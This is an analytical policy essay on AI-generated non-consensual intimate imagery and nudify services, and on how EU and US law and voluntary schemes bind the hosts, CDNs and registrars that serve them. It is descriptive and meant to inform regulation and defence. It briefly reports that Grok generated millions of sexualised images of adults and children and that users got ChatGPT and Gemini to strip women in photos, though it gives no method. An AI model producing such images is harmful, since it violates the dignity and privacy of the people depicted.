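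Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist, told Lawfare that one of the main harms of AI-generated NCII is the use of a person's likeness to create sexual content without consent. If she is right, the customer also wrongs the woman by making the image, before showing it to anyone. A defender of the service could reply that making an image is expression even in private, and that nobody would close a shop for selling pencils to a man who draws his neighbour naked. But unlike the shop, the service makes the image, advertises that use and stores the result.

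Several of the older objections are much weaker here. A hold on a site that offers only a nudify tool blocks almost no lawful use. The site's advertising often supplies the evidence, and there is little public disagreement. EFF's preferred remedy, pursuing the perpetrators, is also harder than usual. Louk lists identifying operators and reaching them across borders among the main obstacles to enforcement.

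AI makes much less difference when the site is a gallery of finished images. Its operator publishes content, as the Daily Stormer did, and a provider has to judge that content. A dedicated NCII gallery differs from a political site because every image in it lacks the subject's consent, which would be equally true if somebody had made the images by hand.

None of this justifies action at every level of the network. In 2023 a backbone carrier, Hurricane Electric, reportedly interfered with traffic to Kiwi Farms by pressuring a customer several steps removed from the forum. EFF called the forum almost universally despised but still condemned this, because such carriers have few competitors and know almost nothing about the sites they affect. The same objection would apply if a carrier interfered with traffic to a nudify site. The site's host and registrar have a contract with its operator or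 a reseller, but a backbone carrier usually doesn't.

### Editors, face swaps and adult generators

The argument from single-purpose services is weakest for the largest known case. In late 2025 X built the chatbot Grok's image editor into its main interface, and within days Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images of adults and children, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard. Few nudify sites can have produced so many so quickly. But a hold on X's domain name would cut off a social network with hundreds of millions of users, so hardly anyone would call it proportionate.

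A small operator loses everything while a large company keeps its domain name because cutting off the large company would do more damage to other users. This may look unfair, but it implies nothing about who deserves more blame. There is also a better remedy against the large company, since the owner of a closed model can, as Louk notes, add safeguards, screen what users put in or restrict access. Regulators and courts can find xAI, which makes Grok, and order it to do so. Ding and colleagues cite reports that users also got ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. The companies that own those products can change them too, without help from a registrar.

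A nudify operator could exploit this leniency by adding a few harmless tools, which is another reason to judge a site by what most of its customers use it for. A provider should also ask whether the operator fixes the abusive function when somebody reports it. An operator who responds to a complaint by renaming the button shows that the business depends on undressing images, unlike an ordinary image editor that blocks the function.

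Face-swap tools are harder to classify. People use them for jokes, films and dubbing, but the same program can put a colleague's face into a pornographic video. Ding and colleagues describe a popular free face-swap program whose page sent beginners to MrDeepFakes, a community built around abuse, for technical support. A host that looked only at what the software can do would miss this connection. Sexual templates, advertisements that promise a video of "anyone", and the absence of any filter are better evidence of abuse than the face-swapping itself. Without such evidence, the provider has good reason to ask for safeguards before it considers ending the service.

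Infrastructure companies could also make the opposite error and cut off consensual adult generators. Some of these produce explicit images of people who do not exist, and others could serve performers who want pictures of themselves. If Redmiles has identified the harm correctly, explicit output is the wrong criterion, and a company that used it would repeat the mistake made with Switter. The criterion should be whether the site sexualises real, identifiable people without checking that they agreed. A box where the customer ticks "I have consent" does not verify consent. Matching the uploaded photo to a live picture of the account holder might, but someone could try to fool the check, and customers would have to give a pornographic service images of their faces. A text-only generator has no photo to check, but if it produces a naked image of a celebrity when a user types her name, it has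 the same problem as a nudify site.

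## What the law requires of infrastructure providers

European law now draws a similar line between nudify services and lawful adult generators. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to businesses that supply or use these systems, and a nudify site's host or registrar normally does neither. The duties of hosts and registrars come mostly from older rules on intermediaries, which differ so much between the EU and the United States that a host can be obliged to act on a complaint in one but not in the other.

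### Publishing, making and offering a tool

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. The text, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)* (2025), defines a digital forgery as an intimate image, made or altered by technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the image shows an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and had not exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor.

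The Act's offences cover only publishing and threats, although AGORA's summary describes the Act as also banning the creation of such images. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody does not break this law. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether a nudify site publishes a picture by delivering it only to the customer who ordered it.

Almost every state also has criminal laws on deepfakes, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Minnesota went further with a law against nudification technology itself, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In July, Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) supported the company's free-speech argument and blamed the law's poor drafting.

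A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing manipulated sexual images where doing so is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply. The directive covers making an image only if the maker then publishes it. Some countries already criminalise more than this. In a June 2025 reply to parliament that Offlimits reproduces, the Dutch justice minister said the country's criminal code covers making, publishing and possessing sexual deepfakes.

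Sharing fake intimate images has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and making or requesting them has been one since February 2026. Under Australian federal law, sharing them has carried a sentence of up to six years in prison since September 2024, but laws against making them are left to the states. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order a hosting company to remove an intimate image, real or altered, within 24 hours.

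| Jurisdiction | Publishing AI-generated NCII of adults | Making it | Offering a nudify tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Crime since May 2025 | No general offence | No specific offence |
| United States, states | Crime in most states | Varies | Banned in Minnesota, subject to xAI's lawsuit |
| European Union | National crimes due by June 2027 | National law; a crime in the Netherlands | Banned since 2 December 2026, with fines |
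| England and Wales | Crime since January 2024 | Crime since February 2026 | Government announced a ban in December 2025 |
| Australia | Federal crime since September 2024 | Crime in some states, such as Victoria | Government promised a ban in September 2025 |

Sexual images of children fall under older and stricter laws in all of these places.

### What the AI Act bans

The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amendment to the AI Act. It prohibits a company from supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, such as a nudify service. It also prohibits supplying a system built for something else if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. This could apply to a general image editor. The European Union gives filters,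 refusal training and a way to report misuse as examples of safeguards.

A supplier whose system is meant to produce intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent, and a tick box hardly provides one.

The ban has two large gaps. It covers only images that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so a realistic picture of a classmate in a bikini usually falls outside it. One site that Offlimits tested refused the word "nude" but accepted "lingerie", so it might be legal under the AI Act. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A boy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo may break his country's criminal law, but the AI Act applies only to the business that sold him the picture.

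Fines reach €35 million or seven percent of worldwide turnover. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is too short to test enforcement, but the European Commission has already sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of these tools. Apple controls an app store and Meta controls social networks, but neither controls the hosting of the sites in ISD's survey.

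### Three kinds of intermediary in the EU

A host's own duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied since February 2024 to all online intermediaries serving the EU, wherever they are based. The DSA divides their services into mere conduit, caching and hosting, and sets out when each kind of provider is protected from liability for what its customers do.

A mere conduit transmits information without choosing or changing it. The DSA's preamble gives registries, registrars, DNS services and certificate issuers as examples. A mere conduit keeps its protection from liability even after being told about illegal content. Caching means storing temporary copies to make delivery more efficient, and the preamble puts CDNs in this category. A caching provider must promptly remove its copy once it learns that the original has been taken down or that a court or authority has ordered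 its removal. Hosting means storing information at a customer's request. A host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act promptly.

The class depends on what the service does, so one company can belong to all three. Cloudflare is a mere conduit as a registrar, a caching provider when it delivers a site that someone else hosts, and a host when it stores the site itself. Vercel often runs a site's program, which makes it a host for that site even though the surveys list it under delivery.

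The caching rule works badly against bulletproof hosts. If the host never removes the original and no authority issues an order, the rule never requires the CDN to remove its copies, however many complaints it receives.

A notice gives a host knowledge only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The AI Act's ban helps here because "illegal content" in the DSA includes information about an illegal service. Before December, a complainant had to explain why a tool that made no public images was unlawful in a given country. She can now cite an EU-wide ban and the site's own price list. A host that ignores her loses the DSA's protection, though national law decides whether it owes her damages.

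### Which procedures bind which provider

The DSA also requires intermediaries to follow certain procedures, and hosts have the most to do.

| Duty under the DSA | Registrar or registry (mere conduit) | CDN (caching) | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an authority what it did about an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the customer about an order and how to challenge it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State its restrictions in its terms and apply them fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
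| Provide a way to report illegal content, and answer reports | No | No | Yes |
| Give the customer reasons for removing content or ending service | No | No | Yes |
| Run an internal complaint system and accept outside dispute bodies | No | No | Only online platforms, with an exception for small ones |

An online platform, such as a social network, is a host that also spreads its users' material to the public. The term does not cover ordinary web-hosting companies.

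An authority's power to issue orders comes from EU or national law other than the DSA. The DSA sets out what a valid order must contain, including the legal basis, the reasons and the location of the material, and what the provider must then report.

These rules protect site owners least where a provider's action does the most damage. If a host deletes one page of snapshare.example, the photo-sharing site with three unlawful pages, the host must normally send the owner its reasons. If a registrar takes all 10,000 pages offline under its own terms, the DSA does not require it to give reasons. The registrar must still apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, and the owner can complain to the national regulator, but without reasons the owner may struggle to show that the registrar acted unfairly. The gap exists because lawmakers assumed that conduits rarely judge content,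 but registrars increasingly do so.

A host's statement of reasons can also expose the complainant. The DSA allows the host to name her in it only where strictly necessary.

### German rulings on a registrar and a CDN

The DSA's protection does not stop a court from ordering an intermediary to end an infringement, and German courts have used this to require registrars to act on some notices. In a 2020 case involving the registrar Key-Systems and a site that offered pirated music, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a registrar must disconnect a domain name after a notice if the violation is clear and easy to recognise and the site's content is overwhelmingly illegal. The complainant must also have pursued the site's operator and host first, unless that had no chance of success.

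The test suits nudify services well, although the case concerned copyright and predates the DSA. A German court might well order the registrar of fakery.example to act, because all 40 of the site's pages support the undressing tool and a complaint to its bulletproof host would be pointless. The court would not order the same for snapshare.example, where 99.97 percent of the pages are lawful.

In 2023 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne went further and held Cloudflare liable for continuing to deliver a music piracy site through its CDN after a record company complained. The court refused to treat the CDN as a neutral cache. It rejected the claim about Cloudflare's public resolver, because that service only looks up addresses. If other courts follow the ruling, a specific notice could oblige a CDN to act even while the original content stays online. But this is one regional court's reading,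 and it fits poorly with the DSA's preamble, which treats CDNs as caching services.

In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which someone had posted a false advertisement on an online marketplace, offering a woman's sexual services and showing her photos. The court held that the marketplace was itself responsible under data protection law and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties. An operator of an NCII gallery is in a similar position. A company that only rents out the server usually processes data on the operator's behalf, so the judgment probably does not apply to it in the same way.

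### Finding the operator

Offlimits argues that nudify sites also break the DSA by hiding who runs them. A site without an EU office must appoint a legal representative in the EU, and if it does not, regulators in every member state may act against it. To fine the site, however, a regulator still has to identify someone responsible for it.

The NIS2 directive, an EU law on cybersecurity, should make the operator easier to find. It requires registries and registrars serving the EU to collect accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and telephone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying it. They must answer a lawful and justified request for the data within 72 hours. These duties also apply to resellers and to the privacy services that most of the sites in ISD's survey use.

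NIS2 has three weaknesses here. It works through national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. It also leaves the method of verification largely open, and confirming an email address shows a registrar that somebody reads it, but not who that person is. Finally, the directive concerns only identity, so it doesn't require a registrar to end service to a nudify operator whose identity has been verified.

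### Section 230 in the United States

Under American law, by contrast, a host that ignores a victim's complaint is usually as protected from civil suits as one that never received a complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Since *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, federal courts have generally held that this protection still applies after the service receives a notice.

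A Texas appeals court applied this to intimate images in 2014. Several women had sued GoDaddy for hosting a "revenge porn" site and failing to remove their pictures. The court ordered the claims against GoDaddy dismissed because the women were trying to hold it responsible for other people's content.

Section 230 also protects a provider that in good faith removes material it considers obscene or otherwise objectionable. A host may therefore keep or drop a nudify site with little legal risk, which explains why American providers' decisions depend heavily on their own policies.

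The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or certain sex-trafficking claims. It also excludes anyone who helped create the content, so a nudify operator, whose software makes the picture, should have difficulty claiming it. A separate federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM violations to NCMEC once they know of them, but not to search for such material.

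California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows civil suits against anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids sexual deepfakes. The law presumes a company liable if it supplies a service that keeps a deepfake pornography site running and continues for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of the violation. This provision fits hosts and CDNs more closely than any federal law does. But a provider would probably argue that Section 230 bars the claim because it overrides inconsistent state laws, and that argument would have a fair chance of succeeding.

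### Knowledge and intent after *Cox v. Sony*

Where Section 230 does not apply, a victim still has to show that the provider shares responsibility for the wrong. Copyright law has the most developed rules on this because it is outside Section 230, and the Supreme Court narrowed them considerably in March 2026. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. They had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices.

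All nine justices ruled for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, explains that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) quotes Justice Thomas's refusal to impose liability "merely for failing to terminate Internet service to infringing accounts".

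A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. An ordinary host, CDN or registrar clearly has such uses. If courts applied the same reasoning to NCII, a nudify API sold to other sites would count as tailored to abuse, because its purpose is to undress people. A host that advertised itself to nudify operators might also be liable for encouraging them.

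*Cox* does not settle such cases, since it interprets copyright law. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* reports that she relied instead on the general law of aiding and abetting, which could also cover other kinds of harm, and that even under that approach Cox had not done enough to be liable. In 2021, a federal judge in California reached a similar result in a suit against Cloudflare over websites that used wedding-dress makers' photos. The judge found that Cloudflare's caching and security services did not materially contribute to the infringement, because the photos would have remained available on the original server without them. Two years later, the Cologne court reached the opposite conclusion about much the same service.

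### Who must remove an image within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the main federal exception to the idea that an American company may ignore a notice. Since 19 May 2026, a "covered platform" has had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

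A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for material from its users or has a regular business that includes publishing, curating, hosting or making available non-consensual intimate images (NCII). The Act excludes internet access providers and email. It also excludes sites that mainly show material they selected themselves, unless their regular business includes NCII.

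The Act does not mention registrars, CDNs or web hosts. A registrar is almost certainly not covered, because it holds no images and could not delete one. A court would probably find that a CDN is not covered either, but this is less certain. A CDN is an online service, its servers hold copies of images, and Congress excluded access providers and email but not CDNs. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the Act also has no exceptions for small businesses or non-profit organisations. But a CDN is not primarily a forum, and a company that delivers millions of lawful sites does not make NCII part of its regular business just because some customers do.

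Among infrastructure providers, web hosts come closest to being covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) lists hosting services among those that the FTC could treat as covered, since the Act does not define what it means to "primarily" provide a forum. A general web host still seems unlikely to be covered, because it rents out machines and its customers run any forum. A file-hosting service where strangers share links to pictures is much more likely to be covered.

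The Act's criminal part also protects infrastructure providers by extending an older defence to the new offences. The defence covers those who only provide access to a network they don't control, including intermediate storage, which describes much of what a CDN does. It is not available to anyone who conspires with the publisher.

The FTC considers nudify sites themselves to be covered. It prepared a warning letter on 20 May that applies the definition to them, and FTC staff sent it to 12 companies (FTC, 2026). In the letter, the FTC criticises them for having no way to request the removal of images. A nudify site could fix that by adding a form and deleting the images people report, while continuing to generate nude images of other people. The Act's removal duty was written for services that display images, so it has little effect on a business that generates them on request.

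Its forfeiture clause could be stronger. When a court sentences someone for publishing NCII, it must also order forfeiture of the material, the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime. Prosecutors can use the clause against domain names, and a registry or registrar must then carry out the court's order even though it has committed no offence.

### One complaint under both systems

Suppose an adult woman finds a fake nude of herself among the sample pictures on fakery.example. This time the site has an ordinary commercial host, and the host, CDN and registrar all sell services in both the EU and the United States. She sends each of them, and the operator, the picture's exact URL, her contact details and a signed statement that she never agreed to it.

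Under EU law, the host must confirm receipt of her notice and give her a decision. Because the violation is easy to recognise, the host must remove the picture promptly or lose its protection from liability. The CDN must delete its stored copy once it learns that the host has removed the picture. The registrar does not have to answer her, though in Germany it might have to act if the host and operator had failed to.

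Under US federal law, the operator has 48 hours to remove the picture. If it ignores her, she can report the site to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advises. Section 230 probably lets the host, the CDN and the registrar ignore her letter. She may also lack a federal civil claim against whoever made the picture, because the existing claim was written for real images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes bills that would extend that claim to AI-generated images or create a parallel one.

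| Recipient of the complaint | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Must stop offering the tool; risks an AI Act fine | Must remove the picture within 48 hours |
| Host | Must answer, and act promptly if the violation is clear | Probably no federal duty; possible liability in California |
| CDN | Must delete its copy once the original is gone or an authority orders it | No clear federal duty; possible liability in California |
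| Registrar | No general duty after a notice; possible duty in Germany | No duty after a notice |

American law sets an exact deadline, but it applies to the operator, who is the least likely to obey. The EU's deadline is vague, but it binds a company that can delete the file and has a business to protect. The difference is greater if the woman asks for the whole tool to be taken down. In the EU, she can tell the host that its customer is selling a banned service, while in most American states she has no comparable rule to cite.

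If fakery.example moves back to a bulletproof host, much of Europe's advantage disappears. The host will ignore its duty to answer her, and the CDN can wait for a removal that will not happen. Outside Germany, she will then depend in both systems on a provider choosing to act or an authority obtaining an order.

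## Voluntary action: complaints, trusted notifiers and registry policies

When no law requires a provider to act, the woman whose picture appears on fakery.example has to rely on the provider's own terms of service and complaint procedure. Some providers also have agreements with trusted notifiers, expert bodies whose reports they prioritise or presume accurate. Most of these procedures and agreements deal with phishing, copyright and CSAM, and are poorly suited to a complaint about a fake nude of an adult.

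### Where a complaint goes

Suppose the woman reports the picture to Cloudflare through its abuse form. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* describes a different response for each service. If the site uses only the CDN, Cloudflare generally forwards the report to the host. If Cloudflare stores the picture, it checks the report against its hosting terms and notifies the customer, and it may remove or block access to the picture if the report is valid. If Cloudflare is only the registrar, it will probably not act against the site, because it considers registrars badly placed to deal with particular content.

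Cloudflare responds more uniformly to phishing, putting a warning page in front of a phishing site whichever of its services the site uses. In the second half of 2025, it took 427,125 such actions against sites that it neither hosted nor had registered. It could not delete those phishing pages either, so its inability to delete a nudify site does not by itself explain why it only forwards the complaint. A better explanation is that phishing victims want the warning, whereas nudify customers would click past it unless the page blocked them completely.

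In advice on collecting evidence, Hardaker warns that some hosts specialising in resisting complaints remove material only from their servers in the region where the authorities are pursuing them. If the report reaches the host, the woman should therefore ask somebody in another country to check whether the picture has gone.

She can also complain to the registry. Identity Digital runs nearly 300 domain endings with 15.6 million names. Its *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026) says that its system opens a case automatically when the evidence reaches a set standard, and an analyst then reviews it and decides whether to escalate it. In that quarter the registry put 6,230 names on a protective hold within 24 hours of a report, before the registrar had acted. Nominet, the registry for .uk, instead advises people in *A safe namespace* to contact the registrar or the police, or to seek an interim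 court order if the matter is very urgent.

Infrastructure companies need evidence, and collecting it is much harder for a victim of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) than for a bank that finds a copy of its login page. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*) interviewed 13 American victims of NCII about reporting it to online platforms. Reporting forced them to look at the material again and to fit their experience into narrow categories, and it often led to no useful action. An infrastructure company is probably harder to deal with than a social network, since the victim must first work out what the company does for the site.

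Qiwei and colleagues note that legal experts still recommend copyright claims as the main way to get intimate images removed. If a woman took the selfie used to make a fake of her, she may own the copyright in it. Cloudflare automated its handling of 64,161 of the 67,941 copyright reports it acted on, so she might get a faster answer by claiming copyright than by complaining that the image depicts her. But a copyright claim can expose her identity to the operator, and it won't help if somebody else took the photo.

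### Published terms and figures

Cloudflare publishes separate figures for NCII, but only for content it hosts. It received 195 reports in the second half of 2025, four times as many as in the first half.

| Reports about hosted content, July–December 2025 | Received | Acted on | Share | Counter-notices and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 258,592 | 177,864 | 69% | 840 |
| Copyright | 121,681 | 67,941 | 56% | 0 |
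| NCII | 195 | 74 | 38% | 0 |
| CSAM | 182 | 77 | 42% | 0 |
| Threats | 176 | 7 | 4% | 0 |

The 38 percent for NCII is the share of reports that either Cloudflare or its customer acted on. The rest include incomplete reports and reports about material that was already gone, so the figure is not an approval rate. More importantly, the table leaves out the complaints that Cloudflare forwards to other hosts, which probably include most of those about nudify sites.

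Cloudflare leaves content to the host except in the case of CSAM. It ends all services, including the CDN, for sites that fail to remove verified CSAM or exist to distribute it, and did so for 1,337 domains in six months. It counts voluntary terminations separately. That count, which would presumably include any nudify site dropped after a complaint, was zero in 2025.

Namecheap, the registrar for more than a third of the nudify sites that ISD counted, forbids illegal use of its services, as Cole reports. That rule clearly covers a gallery of AI-generated NCII, but it gives the abuse desk much less guidance on nudify tools, which few American laws forbid. Namecheap has made a more specific commitment on CSAM through a partnership described below.

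NiceNIC, a smaller registrar, publishes monthly totals. In April 2026, it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domain names, paused 8,160 of the names and later restored 350 (NiceNIC, 2026). It responded in two days on average. Interisle found that security firms had blocklisted 88 percent of NiceNIC's new names, so the high share of reported names it paused, 79 percent, probably reflects its customers more than its standards. The restorations are more informative. NiceNIC restored about one paused name in 23, either because the owner had fixed the problem or because the pause had been a mistake.

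Identity Digital's table has no category for NCII. The closest category is harassment and other abuse of individuals, under which the registry received reports about two domain names in the third quarter of 2026 and put neither on hold. Other NCII complaints may concern some of the 31,889 names listed under "other", so the low count does not show that victims rarely contact the registry. Because the table does not list NCII complaints separately, nobody outside the company can see how it handles them.

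Appeals are similarly hard to track, but the *Anti-Abuse Quarterly Report* (2026) from XYZ, the .xyz registry, records 1,698 requests to lift suspensions in the first three months of the year. The figure covers all requests, whether or not they succeeded, but it suggests that many owners will object if a company gives them a way to do so.

### The Internet Watch Foundation and CSAM

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, runs the most developed notifier scheme. Its analysts open each reported page and assess it under British law, which also covers realistic AI-generated CSAM. If they confirm a report, they seek the material's removal and alert the companies concerned.

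The IWF offers registries two services. Domain Alerts notify a registry when analysts find CSAM under one of its names. The other service, the "hopping list", covers sites that lose a name and return with the same one under a different ending, as if fakery.example became fakery.test. IWF's *Domain Analysis* explains that a name is listed once analysts have found it dedicated to CSAM under at least three endings. Registries can then watch for the name or refuse it. At the end of 2025 the list held 133 names, with 514 recorded moves in total. It covers only exact copies, so an operator can evade it by adding a digit, and IWF analysts regularly see such small changes.

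Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, has paid for other registries to use both services since February 2024. By June 2026 the scheme covered 55 million domain names, according to IWF's *New 'breakthrough' partnership to disrupt spread of child sexual abuse websites* (2026). Registrars can now join too, and Namecheap was among the first to do so. People can also report suspected CSAM through NetBeacon's abuse form, which sends the reports directly to the IWF's analysts. A registrar therefore receives a verified finding, and its own staff do not need to look at the images.

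Few domain names are involved. Identity Digital worked with the IWF on 26 domains in the third quarter of 2026 and resolved the problem on 21 of them. XYZ received IWF reports about 58 domains in the first quarter of that year. Its *Anti-Abuse Quarterly Report Q2 2026* (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter as 19.

A report from the IWF does not automatically lead to a hold. At the end of 2025, Identity Digital had put 34 of 62 domains reported for CSAM on hold. In the third quarter of 2026, it held at most one of 28, although it had received 11,239 reports about them, or about 400 per domain. That average suggests that a few large image-hosting sites accounted for most of the material. Holds are poorly suited to such sites because they also host lawful content.

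The IWF found 1,876 domain names dedicated to selling or distributing CSAM for profit in 2025, down 27 percent from 2024. The number fell from 719 to 34 under .cc but rose from three to 124 under .best. The alerts may have contributed to the fall, but some sellers could have moved to a new top-level domain or to names that analysts have not found.

### The film industry and Donuts

In 2016 the registry Donuts, now part of Identity Digital, agreed that the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, could report pirate sites as a trusted notifier. The music industry later got a similar agreement.

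For years neither side published much about how they used the agreement. TorrentFreak's *RIAA's Pirate Domain Name Policing Efforts Are Unspectacular* reports that the MPA flagged six domains in one quarter of 2022 and four in the next, and that the music industry flagged none in either. In the later quarter, the registry opened 3,225 abuse cases of other kinds, mostly for phishing. The agreement did not lead to mass suspensions, although TorrentFreak easily found other pirate sites under the same domain endings.

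Nobody outside the agreement can judge whether those ten reports were right. The registry did not publish the domain names or describe the content, and the MPA declined to give details, citing a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy matters more here than with the IWF because the studios have a financial interest in every site they report. Identity Digital now says that its contracts with notifiers set standards of evidence and require them to approach providers closer to the content, such as the host, before the registry. Copyright reports must concern infringement that is pervasive and obvious. These conditions are sensible, but without published cases the public cannot check whether the registry and the notifier apply them.

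### Police requests to Nominet

Nominet relies on public authorities instead. Under its *Criminal Practices Policy* (2026), any of 15 British agencies can certify in writing that somebody is using a .uk name for crime. Nominet checks the paperwork, gives the registrant at least 48 hours' notice and then suspends the name for at least 24 months or redirects it to an information page. It can skip the notice if there is significant evidence of imminent harm to the public, but only with senior management's approval. After the suspension, Nominet cancels the name, and anyone can then register it.

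Nominet says it lacks the expertise to assess crime, so it does not review the accusation. A registrant who disagrees has to complain to the agency that made the accusation, and can then go to an ombudsman, the police complaints body or a court. Nominet's own complaints procedure covers only how it applied the policy.

The published record goes back more than ten years. The figures below come from internetnews.me and from Nominet's *32,000 .UK domains suspended as law enforcement and industry keep .UK safe*, *Online Criminal Activity 2020* (2020) and *Tackling Online Criminal Activity* (2024).

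| Year to 31 October | Names suspended | Requests without a suspension | Suspensions reversed | Reversals per 1,000 suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,889 | 16 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 32,813 | 114 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 22,158 | 47 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 1,193 | 3 | 19 | 15.9 |

The number fell again to 913 in the year to October 2024, according to Nominet's *Tackling Online Criminal Activity* (2025). That is less than one in 10,000 of the 10.4 million .uk names reported in Nominet's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). Nearly all of the fall since 2020 comes from one agency, the police unit for intellectual property crime, which made 21,632 requests in 2020, while all the other agencies together made 526. Nominet has also stepped up its own checks, and in the year to October 2024 it suspended 6,315 names after investigating reports from commercial threat lists.

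Neither of the middle columns measures mistakes. A request may lead to no suspension because the registrar has already acted or the owner has fixed the site. Nominet reverses a suspension when the offence has stopped and the agency agrees to release the name, so a reversal does not mean that the agency was wrong. In 2018, 17 reviews led to 16 reversals and one upheld suspension. More than 32,000 names were suspended, so the small number of reviews may mean that the police rarely made mistakes, or that sellers of counterfeit goods found it easier to buy another name than to contest a suspension.

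Nominet's policy could cover a nudify service under .uk, since making or requesting a fake intimate image is a crime in England and Wales. But the policy's examples of the crimes each agency handles, such as fraud, counterfeiting and illegal waste disposal, do not include intimate-image abuse. Local police forces are not on the list of agencies, so if a woman reported the site to her local force, a listed agency would need to take up the case. Nominet also bans names that promote serious sexual offences, but that rule concerns the wording of the name. In the year to October 2024, Nominet flagged 1,012 names as possible breaches of the rule and suspended none.

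### How long removal takes

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, a 2008 paper by Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, compared how quickly different kinds of website were removed. Phishing sites usually disappeared within hours or days, while sites with child abuse images lasted for weeks on average, although the images were illegal almost everywhere. Moore and Clayton attributed the gap to the incentives of whoever requested removal. Banks lost money while a phishing site stayed up, so they hired specialist firms that contacted hosts directly anywhere in the world. Child abuse hotlines generally passed foreign cases to a partner hotline or the police in the host's country, and each handover added delay.

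Hosts can now remove CSAM very quickly. IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* reports that 87 percent of its notices to British hosts in 2024 led to removal within 24 hours, and the fastest removal took four minutes. None of the 24 companies was an IWF member, so hosts evidently respond to its notices without joining. But EU countries hosted 63 percent of the pages the IWF acted on in 2025, and Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted* reports that removal speeds remain inconsistent.

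Individual companies, too, still act faster on phishing than on other abuse. Cloudflare resolved 89 percent of phishing reports about hosted content automatically, in a median time of less than an hour. For reports about hosted content that it did not handle automatically, the median was 154 hours. NCII reports seem to be in this slower group, since Cloudflare mentions automation only for phishing and copyright. Part of the delay is the time the customer gets to respond, which is reasonable in a trademark dispute but harmful when a fake nude is spreading through a school. The 154-hour median is more than three times the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a covered platform.

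Moore and Clayton's explanation still fits reasonably well. Cloudflare received about 1,300 phishing reports for every report of NCII. Security companies have a strong motive to send phishing reports, and to send them in machine-readable form. A woman with one picture to report has just as strong a motive, but she has no staff to help her report it.

### A notifier for adult NCII

A trusted notifier could provide that staff, but it could not simply copy the IWF's method. An IWF analyst can usually confirm CSAM by looking at it, but a picture of an adult doesn't show whether she consented.

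For galleries, the notifier would therefore have to begin with a statement from the person shown. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, already relies on the victim's statement. Adults use it to create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, and participating platforms compare the fingerprint with the images their users upload. This stops copies on those platforms, but the service does not ask registrars or CDNs to act against sites. It also requires a copy of the image, which the victim of a nudify service may never have seen.

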